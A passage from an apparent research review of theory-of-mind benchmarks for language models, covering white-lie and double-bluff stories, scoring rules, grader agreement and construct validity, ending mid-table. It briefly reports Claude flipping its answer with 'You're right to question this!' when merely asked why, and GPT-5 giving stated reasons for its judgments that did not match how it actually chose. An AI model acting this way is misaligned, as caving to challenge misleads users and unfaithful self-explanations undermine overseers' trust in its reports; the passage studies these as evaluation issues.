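*ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has 2,860 multiple-choice questions on theory of mind. The part modelled on the Strange Stories has 201 stories and 407 questions. Most stories have a yes-or-no question about whether the character's remark was true and a four-option question about why the character made it. The researchers wrote the stories in Chinese, had GPT-4 translate them into English and checked the translations by hand.

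They wanted stories that no model could have seen in training, and they say they used no existing test. But at least two of the eight sample stories closely follow Happé's originals. In one, a girl breaks her mother's crystal vase and blames the dog. In the other, a mother brings fish and chips to a child who doesn't look up from the television, and she comments sarcastically on the child's manners.

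The human score comes from 20 graduate students, all native Chinese speakers, who worked through the Chinese version together. The GPT-4 versions date from 2023, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

| Who answered | Questions right | Stories with every question right |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate students, Chinese | 89.2% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), Chinese | 83.0% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), English | 81.1% | 65.7% |
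| GPT-4 (November 2023), Chinese | 76.2% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023), English | 84.0% | 70.1% |

At its best, GPT-4 scored about five points below the students. The November version scored eight points higher in English than in Chinese, a larger difference than the gap between GPT-4's best score and the students' score.

Across all their tasks, Chen and colleagues found that the gap between people and models widened when a story counted as correct only if every answer was right. They took this as a sign that models don't fully understand social situations. On the Strange Stories, arithmetic explains the widening. If someone gets 89.2% of questions right and their errors are scattered at random, they will get both questions right on about 79.6% of stories (0.892² ≈ 0.796), which is the students' score. The same calculation predicts each of GPT-4's scores to within about a point.

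Only 20 of the stories are about white lies. The students got 34 of the 40 questions right (85%), and GPT-4 got between 29 and 33 when it answered directly. When the researchers told it to reason step by step, its scores ranged from 26 to 36. Forty questions are too few to tell whether GPT-4 is better or worse than the students.

Some of the students' errors may come from the stories themselves. In the sample white lie, Mr Zhao takes a business partner to an expensive restaurant. The partner seems to like a dish that is too salty, and Mr Zhao praises it. The intended answer is that he wants to be polite and avoid embarrassment. But another option is that he hopes to gain an advantage in future business, which is also plausible at a business dinner. In the hat story, by contrast, Peter has nothing obvious to gain.

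### Eleven of Happé's types in CogToM

*CogToM*, published in January 2026, has 8,513 questions in 46 tasks. Eleven of the tasks are named after Strange Stories types, including the white lie and the double bluff. Misunderstandings appear in a separate task based on another test. In that task's sample item, a flight attendant sees a passenger wiping his forehead and offers to turn on the air conditioning, unaware that he has spilled whiskey on himself.

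For most tasks, the researchers wrote five to ten sets of questions and used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to generate about a hundred more, with answers. Team members checked the results. Two trained graduate students then answered each question independently, and another team member settled disagreements and revised or discarded faulty items.

In the checks, the students agreed on all of the double bluffs and 96% of the white lies, but on only 73% of the misunderstandings. The team also judged almost a quarter of the questions or answers for the misunderstandings defective. Misunderstandings are evidently hard to turn into questions with one right option.

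*CogToM* gives no separate human test score, but the checks allow an estimate for white lies. Both students chose GPT-5.1's answer on 96.1% of the questions and exactly one did on the rest, so on average a student matched it about 98% of the time. This probably overstates how well an untrained person would do, because the students had studied examples of each task.

The researchers tested 22 models released between 2023 and late 2025. They plotted the white-lie scores and reported that most results for the wider category of non-literal remarks fell between 80% and 95%. On tasks covered by earlier collections, which include white lies, average accuracy per question was most often between 90% and 100%. Recent models therefore score close to the students on short multiple-choice questions about white lies. GPT-5.1 had an advantage because it had written most of the questions and their first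 answers.

Answer options can also supply part of the reasoning. *CogToM*'s sample double bluff is the captured soldier's story with the armies swapped. The first question is why the captors searched the mountains when the prisoner had said the tanks were by the sea, and the correct option is that they were sure he would lie. The second is why he told the truth, and the correct option is that he knew they would not believe him. Readers of the published story have to supply this explanation themselves, but in *CogToM* they only have to recognise it, just after a question about the captors' distrust.

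### White lies inside conversations

*TactfulToM* objected that 20 short white lies were too few for a reliable test and that real white lies come up in conversation. It collected examples from interviews and social media and produced 100 outlines. Each outline has a lie, a real reason for telling it and, in most cases, a truth that the lie conceals.

GPT-4o turned the outlines into conversations in four steps. It had detected white lies poorly in early trials, so the researchers never asked it to write a white lie. They gave it one piece of the outline at a time and usually generated each part three or four times before choosing the best. Of the four characters, the liar and an accomplice know everything, an observer may know the truth but nothing more, and the target hears only the lie. Characters leave to make a phone call or hand in some papers, and the others talk while they are away.

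For the final check, the researchers screened 79 people on Prolific and kept 21. Three of them reviewed each conversation for incoherence, unsafe content or an unconvincing white lie. Individual readers flagged seven of the 100 conversations, but no conversation was flagged by a majority of its readers. The researchers then used templates to produce 6,700 questions.

#### Jamey's excuse

In the conversation printed in the paper, Pearl, Jamey, Marithza and Donyae are planning a cooking night. Pearl and Donyae leave. Jamey tells Marithza that casual places are nicer than upscale ones, which get expensive. Donyae comes back and leaves again. When Pearl returns, she suggests trying a new, apparently upscale Italian restaurant at the weekend. Jamey says it sounds amazing but work makes it impossible.

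The templates lead to questions like these:

| Question | Intended answer |
|---|---|
| Was what Jamey told Pearl true? | No |
| Why did Jamey say it? | To decline politely without making Pearl feel bad about her choice |
| Who knows why Jamey would rather not go? | Jamey and Marithza |
| What does Jamey believe about Pearl that makes the lie possible? | That she doesn't know the real reason |
| Who can tell whether the excuse is true? | Jamey and, by the test's design, Marithza |

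The wrong options for the second question are that Jamey really has to work, dislikes Pearl or already has dinner plans.

Nobody in the conversation mentions whether Jamey is free that weekend, so the excuse could be true even though Jamey has a motive for lying. Suppose that Jamey has to work with probability w and would then say so, and that if free, Jamey would invent the excuse with probability e. The excuse is more likely to be a lie than the truth only if (1 − w)e is greater than w. If Jamey works one weekend in five, e has to be above one in four, which a reader could reasonably doubt. Marithza can't tell whether the excuse is true either, because she knows only that Jamey has a reason to avoid the restaurant.

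The conversation belongs to the hardest of three levels. At the easiest level, someone states a fact that contradicts the lie, such as that the speaker has no plans. At the middle level, someone states a vaguer fact, such as that the speaker hasn't decided what to do. At the hardest level, nobody mentions the truth, and the reader has to infer the lie from the motive.

#### Scores for people and models

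Twelve people answered questions on 15 of the conversations, with two or three people per conversation. The paper breaks the model scores down by kind of lie. The table below combines these scores, which cover 84 conversations, for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, both told to reason step by step.

| Question | People | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the statement true? | 92% | 71% | 58% |
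| Why did the character say it? (with options) | 95% | 54% | 75% |
| What does a character believe, or think another believes? | 88% | 73% | 65% |
| Does this character know the fact? | 90% | 82% | 82% |
| Can this character tell whether the statement is true? | 91% | 54% | 54% |

Both models could usually work out who knew a fact, but they did little better than chance when they had to use this to decide who could see through the lie. People answered the last two questions by listing names, whereas the models' figures come from a yes-or-no question about each character. When the models had to list every name correctly, GPT-4o's score for who could see through the lie fell to 7% and DeepSeek-V3's to 27%. The human figure of 90.65% can't come from marking 30 to 45 whole lists right or wrong, so people probably got credit for partly correct lists. The yes-or-no scores are therefore the fairer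 comparison, and they still show a large gap between the models and people.

Models trained to reason did not consistently do better. On the question about motive, OpenAI's o1 got 38%, below GPT-4o. DeepSeek's R1 got 68%, which was higher than DeepSeek-V3's score when V3 answered directly but lower than its score when V3 reasoned step by step.

*TactfulToM* emphasises that even the best model got both the truth and the motive right in fewer than half the conversations. DeepSeek-V3's separate scores would give roughly that result if the two were independent (0.58 × 0.75 ≈ 0.44), so the combined figure adds little to the separate scores.

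The kind of lie made an enormous difference to the question about motive.

| Purpose of the lie | Conversations | GPT-4o, options | DeepSeek-V3, options | GPT-4o, own words | DeepSeek-V3, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting out of something | 36 | 25% | 50% | 17% | 28% |
| Protecting a child's imagination | 9 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 22% |
| Softening sad news | 7 | 0% | 100% | 14% | 14% |
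| Building someone's confidence | 16 | 81% | 94% | 31% | 38% |
| Hiding a mistake | 16 | 88% | 88% | 44% | 38% |
| All | 84 | 54% | 75% | 23% | 30% |

The models had the most trouble with excuses like Jamey's. GPT-4o recognised 26 of the 36 as false but chose the kind motive for only nine, so in at least 17 conversations it recognised the lie but got the reason wrong. DeepSeek-V3 recognised only 16 of the 36 as false, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, when it answered directly, only three. These models too often accepted false excuses as true, whereas a test with honest speakers would check for the opposite bias.

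In the row about sad news, every OpenAI model got all seven questions wrong, and every other model got them all right. The questions may well have had nearly identical options, in which case they amount to little more than one question.

Excuses also make up 43% of the conversations that the models answered. People answered 15 conversations, which the researchers chose for a balanced mix of the five kinds. If that means three of each, people saw proportionally fewer excuses, the hardest kind. If each kind counted equally, DeepSeek-V3 would score 86% on motive and GPT-4o 59%, compared with 95% for people. That would cut DeepSeek-V3's gap with people by more than half.

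### Choosing a motive and stating one

DeepSeek-V3's score on motive fell from 75% with options to 30% when it had to answer in its own words, and GPT-4o's fell from 54% to 23%. The researchers conclude that options inflate scores and that models struggle to come up with the kind motive themselves. This is plausible, because a model can pick out the option that Jamey is protecting Pearl's feelings even if it would not have produced that idea unprompted. It can also rule out the option that Jamey dislikes Pearl, since nothing in the conversation supports it.

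Lucky guesses explain only a small part of the drop. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and picks one of four options at random for the rest, it will score k + (1 − k)/4 on average. DeepSeek-V3's score of 75% would then mean that it could answer about 67% of the questions without guessing, and GPT-4o's 54% would mean about 38%. Both estimates are far above the models' scores without options.

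The marking probably explains some of the rest. A program, rather than a person, matched each free answer to the closest of the four options and counted it as right if that option was correct. The table shows the results when closeness was measured by similarity of meaning. The researchers also tried counting shared words and using DeepSeek-V3 as a judge.

Matching can go wrong even when the answer is good. For example, "Jamey doesn't really have to work this weekend but wants to spare Pearl's feelings" gives the kind motive, but it also shares a string of words with the wrong option, that Jamey has to work this weekend. Matching may therefore treat an answer that mentions the excuse to reject it as one that accepts it.

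The scores are suspicious. Assigning answers to options at random would mark 25% of them right, and the four models scored between 10% and 36% across the three methods. Qwen2.5 scored 10% under the shared-word count and 25% under the judge. On lies that protect a child's imagination, such as telling a child that Santa is real, GPT-4o chose the right motive all nine times but apparently never stated it. It is hard to believe that GPT-4o can't explain why parents say this. But the judge gave GPT-4o only 17% overall, so poor word matching can't fully explain the low scores.

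People never answered in their own words, so it is also unclear how far their scores would have dropped without answer options. Many would probably have written that Jamey doesn't like expensive restaurants, which is sensible but leaves out Pearl's feelings. *TactfulToM* itself classes such excuses as lies that benefit both sides, so the selfish reason is part of the truth. There is fairly good evidence that options help models, but we can't tell from these numbers by how much.

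### Why the short stories are easier

Models do not generally need multiple-choice options to explain a white lie. The recent reasoning models lost no points on the short white-lie stories. GPT-4 lost almost none in 2023, a year before GPT-4o came out, so more recent training can't be the main reason these results differ from those on *TactfulToM*.

| | Published white lies | White lies in ToMBench and CogToM | White lies in TactfulToM |
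|---|---|---|---|
| Length | A few sentences | About 66 and 84 words on average | About 33 turns, or 1,100 word fragments |
| Who knows what | The speaker knows, the hearer doesn't | Usually the same | Differs among four people who come and go |
| Is the truth stated? | Yes, as the speaker's real opinion | Yes, in the printed samples | Clearly, vaguely or not at all |
| Answer | Own words | Options | Options, or own words matched to options |

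*TactfulToM* allows a comparison only on the third difference. When someone stated a contradicting fact, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both judged 79% of the lies correctly. When the truth never came up, GPT-4o fell to 61% and DeepSeek-V3 to 35%. On multiple-choice questions about motive, DeepSeek-V3 fell from 88% to 65% and GPT-4o from 56% to 43%.

This is decent but not conclusive evidence that models rely on having the truth stated. The researchers did not write every lie at all three levels, so the levels may contain different mixtures of lies. Some of the drop may also reflect reasonable caution about excuses that nobody contradicts. But GPT-4o scored only 56% on motive even at the easiest level, so it also has trouble when the truth is stated.

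A better experiment would change one thing at a time. Researchers could put Peter's opinion of the hat into a long conversation while he and his aunt come and go, and then remove the line where he calls it ugly. They could also rewrite Jamey's excuse as a short story stating that Jamey is free at the weekend. If people and models answered every version in their own words and human raters marked all the answers, the scores would show how much each difference matters.

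## Disagreements over how to score the answers

Letting people and models answer in their own words avoids the problems of multiple choice, but raters need a rule for scoring the answers. The studies of language models use different rules, so an answer that earns full marks in one study can earn half marks or nothing in another.

### Sample answers to two stories

Babarczy and colleagues print the scoring guide for the captured soldier's story. Applied to short answers, it works like this:

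| Answer to "Why does he say that?" | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| They won't believe him, so they'll search by the sea | 2 | It gives the captors' disbelief and what follows from it |
| He realises they'll look in the other place | 2 | It gives the prisoner's insight into the captors |
| It's a double bluff | 2 | It names the trick |
| To save his army's tanks | 1 | It gives only the outcome |
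| To mislead them | 1 | It says that he deceives them but not how |
| He was scared | 0 | It gives a motive that misses the double bluff |

None of the 2-point answers contains all five steps of a full explanation, so a rater has to assume that someone who writes "it's a double bluff" could explain the missing steps.

For the story about the brothers and the paddle, the supplement to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* gives one example answer for each score. The failing answer, that Jim will not look in the cupboard because Simon has told him the paddle is under the bed, contradicts the question's premise. Answering that Jim will check both places because he can't trust Simon earns 1 point, and answering that he believes the opposite of what Simon said earns 2.

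The middle answer could earn any of the three marks, depending on the rule. Strachan and colleagues gave it 1 point because Jim doesn't use Simon's dishonesty to work out where the paddle is. Under the 2009 guide, recognizing that Jim knows Simon lies is enough for full credit, and a generous rater could read "can't trust him" that way. Babarczy and colleagues gave 0 to any answer with flawed reasoning, and a strict rater could object that checking both places doesn't explain why Jim goes to the cupboard.

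### Must an answer name a mental state?

Strachan and colleagues describe a partial success as an explanation of events in non-mental terms. But the scoring guide for the tank story gives 1 point for "to mislead them", even though that describes an intention, and no points for "he was scared", which describes a feeling. An answer earns 2 points only if it includes the particular thought that makes the plan work.

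The Italian version of the test has a looser scoring rule. Each story's one point still depends on both the truth question and the "why" question, but Attanasio and colleagues accepted physical explanations as well as mental ones. Physical explanations include results, so "to save his army's tanks" would presumably pass under this rule, although the tank story is not in the Italian test.

| Answer | Truth question | 0-1-2 guide | Italian rule |
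|---|---|---|---|
| They won't believe him | Right | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| To save his army's tanks | Right | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| They won't believe him | Wrong | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| He was scared | Right | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 |

Someone who gave only outcomes for all eight stories would score 50% under the first rule and could score 100% under the second.

The argument for requiring an answer to mention a thought is that an outcome alone doesn't show whether someone understood the story. The nine-year-old who expected the captors to believe the prisoner, and someone to move the tanks in time, could also have written "to save his army's tanks". The argument against is that "Why does he say that?" can be answered correctly without mentioning a thought. It has several true answers, and a person who gives the shortest one may know the others. The Italian researchers separately recorded whether each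 explanation was mental or physical, as Happé did in 1994, and found that both versions of ChatGPT mostly gave mental ones. Two separate figures seem better than one combined score, since a reader can then see whether a respondent was wrong or merely brief.

The scoring rule could change how GPT-4 compares with adults. In the 2024 data, 105 of the 400 human answers did not get full credit. Under the 0-1-2 guide, people would have averaged 87% of the available points if all 105 had earned 1 point, and 74% if all had earned 0. GPT-4 averaged over 99%, so it would lead in either case. If partial answers counted as correct, the human average could in principle reach 100%, but it would probably be lower, because Strachan and colleagues report that partial successes were infrequent. Among the models, partial successes were most common for LLaMA2-70B, so a looser rule could raise its score the most.

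An answer can also use many mental-state words without explaining anything. Strachan and colleagues sorted the explanations that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 added to correct answers in a variant of their faux pas test, in which someone makes a tactless remark without knowing the relevant facts. The most common kind was circular. One example was that Lisa probably didn't know the curtains were new, since she made her comment without realising that Jill had just bought them. Few explanations went beyond the story to account for the mistake. All of these answers counted as correct because the score depended only on whether the model answered that the speaker didn't know.

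### Coherent answers that the author did not intend

Some answers give a sensible motive that differs from the one in the scoring guide. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, three model set-ups lost points on the hide-and-seek story because their answers attributed the player's choice of the shed to its better concealment rather than to a double bluff.

The argument for marking down coherent but unintended explanations is that the test needs a fixed standard for correct answers. Happé wrote her stories so that the context would leave one natural explanation, which many autistic participants had difficulty finding. If raters accepted every coherent motive, someone who always preferred a practical reason to a social one could get full marks, and the test would miss the difference it was designed to detect.

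However, this argument depends on the story having one natural explanation, which researchers can check by asking readers. De Haan and colleagues tested only models, so their study doesn't show how many people would also have said that the shed was the better place to hide. If 15 out of 50 adults gave that reason, it would be hard to call it an error in a model.

Strachan and colleagues dealt with a similar case in their faux pas test. Alice, who has won a story competition, tells Emma she is sorry about Emma's story before Emma has heard the result. When Emma asks what she means, Alice says "Oh nothing". The test question is whether Alice realised that Emma hadn't heard. The intended answer is no, because she didn't realise it when she spoke. But she evidently realised it a moment later, so "yes" is also reasonable. Both people and models gave answers based on the second reading, and the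 researchers accepted them for this one story. They also checked that the overall results stayed the same when they left the story out.

The researchers made a bigger change to the scoring after looking at the human answers. The original faux pas test requires four correct answers per story. The first question is whether someone said something they shouldn't have, and the correct answer is yes. A sizeable minority of people answered no because they thought the speaker didn't know any better and so had done nothing wrong. These people usually understood the story but took the question to be about blame. The researchers therefore scored only the last question, about what the speaker knew.

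| Compared with people | Last question only | All four questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40 points lower | 27 points lower |
| GPT-3.5 | 80 points lower | 67 points lower |
| LLaMA2-70B | 10 points higher | 13 points higher |

The figures are percentage points. The columns are not strictly comparable, because the second apparently includes five new stories as well as the ten published ones. But the models' scores hardly changed between the two rules while people's fell significantly, so much of GPT-4's smaller deficit comes from the scoring rule. Strachan and colleagues had a sound reason for their choice, and they published both sets of results. But their choice gave people the benefit of the doubt when they misread a story coherently, and the models didn't fully get the same treatment in the hide-and-seek case.

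### Reasoning, follow-up questions and second thoughts

Researchers have to decide whether to mark the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes before its answer. De Haan and colleagues marked these steps for the models that displayed them but asked GPT-5 for a separate explanation. Raters therefore judged a rough draft from some models and a finished explanation from GPT-5.

Marking the draft is useful because it can show that a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, or that it thought of the double bluff before choosing something else. But people are not marked on thoughts they don't write down. Someone who considers a double bluff, rejects it and writes "the shed hides him better" gets credit only for the written answer. Extra text can also lose a model marks, since Babarczy and colleagues asked the models to include their reasoning and gave 0 for faulty reasoning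 or factual slips.

A rater who scores a model's explanation also cannot be sure that it describes how the model chose its answer. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and Zhao and colleagues measured it in a different task, in which GPT-5 had to decide which of two answers came from a person. GPT-5 cited greater detail as a sign of AI writing, but its choices linked greater detail with human writing. On a scale from −1 to 1, the match between its stated and actual use of such features was about 0.30, which was above chance but lower than the match for human judges in the same experiment.

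Researchers also differ over follow-up questions, which psychologists often allow. The original hinting task has an extra prompt for people whose first answer is incomplete, and Happé's testers read a story again after a wrong answer to the truth question. Strachan and colleagues left the extra prompt out of their hinting task, which made their scores more conservative. In one of their faux pas variants they did use a prompt, and gave 2 points for a correct answer without it and 1 point for a correct answer after it.

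De Haan and colleagues also gave 1 point when a model changed its answer with a proper explanation. In one of their altered false-belief tasks, Jake puts toys in a box, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. Claude, with its reasoning switched off, first answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied, "You're right to question this!" and explained that Jake would remember putting the toys in himself.

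Half credit seems fair as a measure of whether a model can find the right answer, but it is too generous as a measure of what the model would tell a user, since a user who accepted the first reply would have been misled. The question "Why?" may also have worked as a hint. Claude treated it as a challenge, although a researcher would ask the same question after a correct answer.

Another weakness of the rule is that it gives the same point for moving away from a correct answer as for moving towards one. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model reverses itself whenever it is asked why. It is right either before or after being asked, so it can score 1 point out of 2 on every item if its explanations are good enough. A score of 50% could then come from a model that is right half the time and stands by its answers, or from one that always reverses them. Counting the two kinds of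 reversal separately would distinguish these models.

### Answers that do not commit

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did badly on the faux pas test mainly because they didn't give definite answers. When asked whether Lisa, the speaker in one story, knew that the curtains were new, GPT-4 answered that the story left this unclear. Only two of 349 responses claimed that the speaker did know. Under the strict rule, a response earned the point only if it said that the speaker didn't know.

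Strachan and colleagues then marked the same responses again under a more lenient rule, which also accepted responses that mentioned the right answer as one possibility. "She might not have remembered, or she might have" passes only under the lenient rule. The scores rose marginally, with no significant change in the models' overall performance. In most of the errors, the model must therefore have said only that the story doesn't tell us, without explicitly raising the possibility that the speaker didn't know.

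Changing the question made much more difference. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 gave the right answer every time. GPT-3.5 also improved, although it needed a further prompt on about 3% of items and failed to recognise the tactless remark on about 9%. GPT-4's low score on the original question was therefore mostly due to caution, which the new question revealed more clearly than lenient marking could have.

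The strongest reason to accept a hedged answer is that the story doesn't settle the matter. GPT-4 hedged more than people did, but its hedging was sensible because it hedged most when the speaker's remark gave the least evidence. In six new stories, it was unsure in 7% of responses when the remark was tactless, 19% when the remark suggested that the speaker knew, and 47% when the remark gave no indication either way. People were unsure in 4%, 0% and 9% of cases, respectively.

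The reason to reject hedged answers is that a model can pass by listing every plausible motive. If a story has four plausible motives and a model has no idea which is right, it passes 25% of the time by naming one and 100% of the time by naming all four. Raters could remove this advantage by dividing the credit by the number of motives in the answer. A model that named k of the four at random would include the right one with probability k/4 and then receive 1/k of the credit, so its average score would be 25% for any k. A model that could narrow the choice to two would still do better, averaging 50%.

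Some vague answers would fail even under a lenient rule. In its failed answer to the Italian version of the paddle story, GPT-3.5 wrote that the brother might be sceptical but might still check under the bed. It didn't mention the cupboard, the right answer, even as a possibility.

### How well graders agree

Strachan and colleagues had five experimenters mark the answers. Each marked all the sessions of one test and a fifth of the sessions of another, so that the researchers could compare two sets of marks. Initial agreement was over 95% across all the tests. It was lowest, at over 88%, for the answers from people and GPT-3.5 on the Strange Stories. The whole group then discussed the disputed answers and settled on a mark for each.

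With 88% agreement, raters disagree on about one answer per person over eight stories. Some of that agreement could be luck, because most answers earned full credit and even two careless raters would often agree. If each gave full credit to a random 74% of the answers, they would agree on whether an answer deserved it about 62% of the time (0.74² + 0.26² ≈ 0.62). An agreement of 88% is roughly 70% of the way from 62% to perfect agreement. This is good enough for comparing groups, since random disagreements largely cancel out over 400 answers. But a bias that all the raters shared, such as a liking for well-written answers, could still distort the comparison.

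Other studies had fewer checks. Three researchers marked the Italian answers independently, then discussed any differences until they agreed. This is a careful method, but it doesn't show how often they had differed. One person marked all the answers for Babarczy and colleagues, so there was no second set of marks to compare.

Some researchers have replaced human raters with model graders, which are much faster. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 and Llama3-70b, which agreed on 86 to 100% of the answers, depending on the model being graded. But both graders were also among the nine models being graded, and both received full marks. Li and colleagues measured the reliability of the marks by comparing the two graders, which can't reveal mistakes they share.

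*Large language models for autism* (Poglitsch, Reiss and colleagues, 2025) offers a more useful comparison, with human experts. It tested GPT-4o as a grader for a computer game meant to help autistic people practise social skills. Animated characters act out short scenes, and the player answers questions about them. In the white-lie scene, Kevin dislikes the new office chairs but praises them to avoid disagreeing with his boss. In a matching scene, Melissa truthfully tells a friend that she loves lasagne.

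Twenty-one people, some of them autistic, completed the game. Four psychologists with 4.5 to 25 years of experience each marked half of the answers, and the researchers averaged their marks. GPT-4o marked all the answers in under four minutes, for 24 US cents. Its marks did not differ significantly from the experts' for the full set of answers (p = 0.75) or for the two Strange Stories scenes (p = 0.16).

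The test used by Poglitsch and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that GPT-4o can grade such answers reliably, because it compares the overall spread of marks rather than the marks for each answer. If the experts and GPT-4o each failed two answers out of ten, with none in common, the test would find no difference even though they disagreed on four of the ten. The answers were also easy to mark, since most were correct, graders could not give partial credit, and each scene ended with two questions about plain facts. The result is decent evidence that GPT-4o was about as lenient as the experts, but it only weakly supports the claim that GPT-4o would agree with them about a particular answer.

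Zhao and colleagues used a better check in their study, in which GPT-4o classified the reasons that judges gave for their decisions. Two researchers also classified 379 of these reasons, and the team compared their classifications with GPT-4o's one by one. Agreement on whether a reason mentioned a given feature of the text was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and reached 0.96 in the final run. Both figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers had refined GPT-4o's instructions on the same 379 reasons. But the method is the right one, and researchers could easily apply it to Strange Stories answers.

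### Telling human answers from AI answers

Raters should ideally not know who wrote an answer, as in the study by Jones and colleagues. But an experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that removing the name is not enough to hide the source.

The researchers paired each full-credit model answer with a full-credit human answer to the same story, giving 119 pairs for GPT-4 and 120 for GPT-5. They measured 12 features of each answer, including its length, spelling mistakes, punctuation and repetition. A simple statistical model used the differences within each pair to predict which answer was human. It was right 98.3% of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5, compared with 50% for guessing.

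| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Longer than human answers | About the same |
| Typing errors | Fewer | Fewer |
| Other main sign | More repetition | Denser punctuation |

More than 3,800 people also judged one pair each. They did better than chance, but less so with GPT-5 than with GPT-4. On a measure where 0 means guessing, their score for picking out the AI answer fell from 1.36 to 0.77, and their score for picking out the human answer fell from 1.10 to 0.27. Many still relied on length, which no longer distinguished AI answers from human ones. GPT-5 did much better at the same task, scoring about 2 on both versions.

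A rater who has read hundreds of answers may therefore have a good idea which ones came from a model, and a model grader may have a better one. This doesn't show that their marks are biased. The judges also had an easier task than raters do, because they saw two answers side by side and knew that exactly one was human. But the researchers can't assume that raters are blind just because the answers have no names on them. Correcting the spelling and standardising the punctuation before marking would remove two of the clearest signs with little risk. Shortening GPT-4's answers would be riskier, because whoever shortened them would have to decide which parts mattered.

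### Do longer answers earn more points?

The experiment can't show whether length raises a mark, because every answer in it received the same mark. Strachan and colleagues posted all their answers and marks online, so anyone can check whether longer human answers scored higher. A correlation would still be hard to interpret, since people who understand a story better may also have more to say about it.

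Researchers could test whether raters reward length by changing how long an answer is without changing its content. They could take a 1-point answer such as "to save his army's tanks", add two sentences that only retell the story, and give the short and long versions to different raters. They could also cut the repetition from 2-point answers. If the padded answers gained points or the trimmed ones lost them, the raters would be rewarding length.

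A longer answer can also deserve a higher score, because it has more chances to include the idea that earns the points. How much length helps depends on how mistakes are scored. Suppose each sentence has a 50% chance of containing the key idea and, independently, a 10% chance of containing an error.

| Sentences | Errors ignored | Any error means 0 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45% |
| 2 | 75% | 61% |
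| 3 | 88% | 64% |
| 4 | 94% | 62% |

If raters ignore errors, every extra sentence improves the chance of full credit. Under a rule like that of Babarczy and colleagues, extra sentences soon stop helping, and beyond three sentences, longer answers score worse. GPT-3.5 lost the point for its answer about the kittens in the Italian test in much this way. It explained the motive correctly but added a mistake about whether the remark was true.

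## Whether the test measures the same thing in a model as in a person

Even if raters agreed on every mark, a high score would not by itself show that a model has theory of mind. That conclusion depends on three premises:

1. In people, scores on the mental-state stories track the ability to work out what others think, want and intend.
2. The stories make the same demands on a model as on a person.
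3. No simpler process explains the model's success.

Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls theory-of-mind tests for models a clear case of this problem, because passing a human test doesn't show that a model has a robust ability that carries over to new situations.

### What control stories can show

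The evidence for the first premise is fairly good. Much of it comes from control stories, such as the nature stories of White and colleagues, which made it unlikely that poor reading caused the autistic children's low scores.

The control stories separate the ability to work out a character's thoughts from general comprehension. Suppose a reader follows a story with probability g and, having followed it, works out the character's thoughts with probability t. The reader then gets a share g of the control stories right and g × t of the mental-state stories. If two groups both get 90% of the controls right, but the first gets 81% of the mental-state stories right and the second 45%, then t is 0.9 for the first group and 0.5 for the second.

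There is no such gap for a strong model. In Babarczy and colleagues' study, GPT-4o scored close to full marks on both the mental-state and the physical stories, so g and t are both close to 1. This is good evidence that GPT-4o has no special difficulty with mental states. But t is only a success rate. A model could get the captured soldier's story right by keeping track of what the captors expect, by being good at explaining events of any kind, or by recognising a familiar plot, and in each case it could also get full marks on the controls. So although control stories can locate the cause of a failure, they can't show which of these processes led to a correct answer.

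The human evidence also concerns differences between people, who have similar brains and learn in similar ways. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024) accept that a person's success on one theory-of-mind task can indicate a wider ability, but argue that this inference doesn't hold for models.

### Different demands on people and models

The second premise is doubtful even when people and models read the same words. In the Sally and Anne task, a child has to set aside what they know about the ball. Strachan and colleagues suggest in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* that this may be easier for GPT models, which have no body and so no perspective of their own to set aside, though they did not test this explanation. If they are right, models don't face some of the difficulty that these tasks pose for people.

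The question at the end of each story also helps models more than people. People attribute goals and feelings even to simple shapes moving on a screen, and find it hard to stop. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) points out that models often need a prompt to do anything similar. "Why does he say that?" is such a prompt, so a model that answers it well can explain a double bluff when asked, but might not notice one in an ordinary conversation.

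Strachan and colleagues describe this as a difference between competence, what a system is able to do, and performance, what it does in a given situation. Their main example is the faux pas test, on which GPT-4 scored low until they asked it which explanation was more likely. They conclude that GPT models may be able to infer mental states but, unlike people, don't do so spontaneously to reduce uncertainty. Similarly, Holl-Etten and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored above adult benchmarks on one test of social stories, but across their three tests it used words such as "maybe" in up to 42% of its responses.

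A model may also score well without competence, since LLaMA2-70B's high score on the same test apparently came from a bias in its answers.

### Altered false-belief tasks

The best-known attempt to expose a simpler process used false-belief tasks. In early 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 could solve them about as well as nine-year-olds. In one task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside the bag, but she reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly completed the story by saying that she believes the bag is full of chocolate.

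In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed a story so that Sam should no longer believe the bag contains chocolate, and measured how likely GPT-3.5 was to continue with "chocolate" anyway.

| Version | Probability of "chocolate" | Is "chocolate" right? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | Yes |
| The bag is transparent | 95% | No |
| Sam can't read | 98% | No |
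| A friend has told Sam about the popcorn, and she believes the friend | 97% | No |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | No |

The answers also depended on details that should not matter. With the transparent bag, "She loves eating" was completed with "popcorn" more often than "chocolate", but an accidental extra space in the prompt reversed this.

Shapira and colleagues extended Ullman's changes to a larger set of stories and tested newer models. The next table covers stories in which someone moves an object while another person is away. The older model is OpenAI's davinci-002.

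| Version | Older model | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tells the absent person about the move | – | 83.3% |
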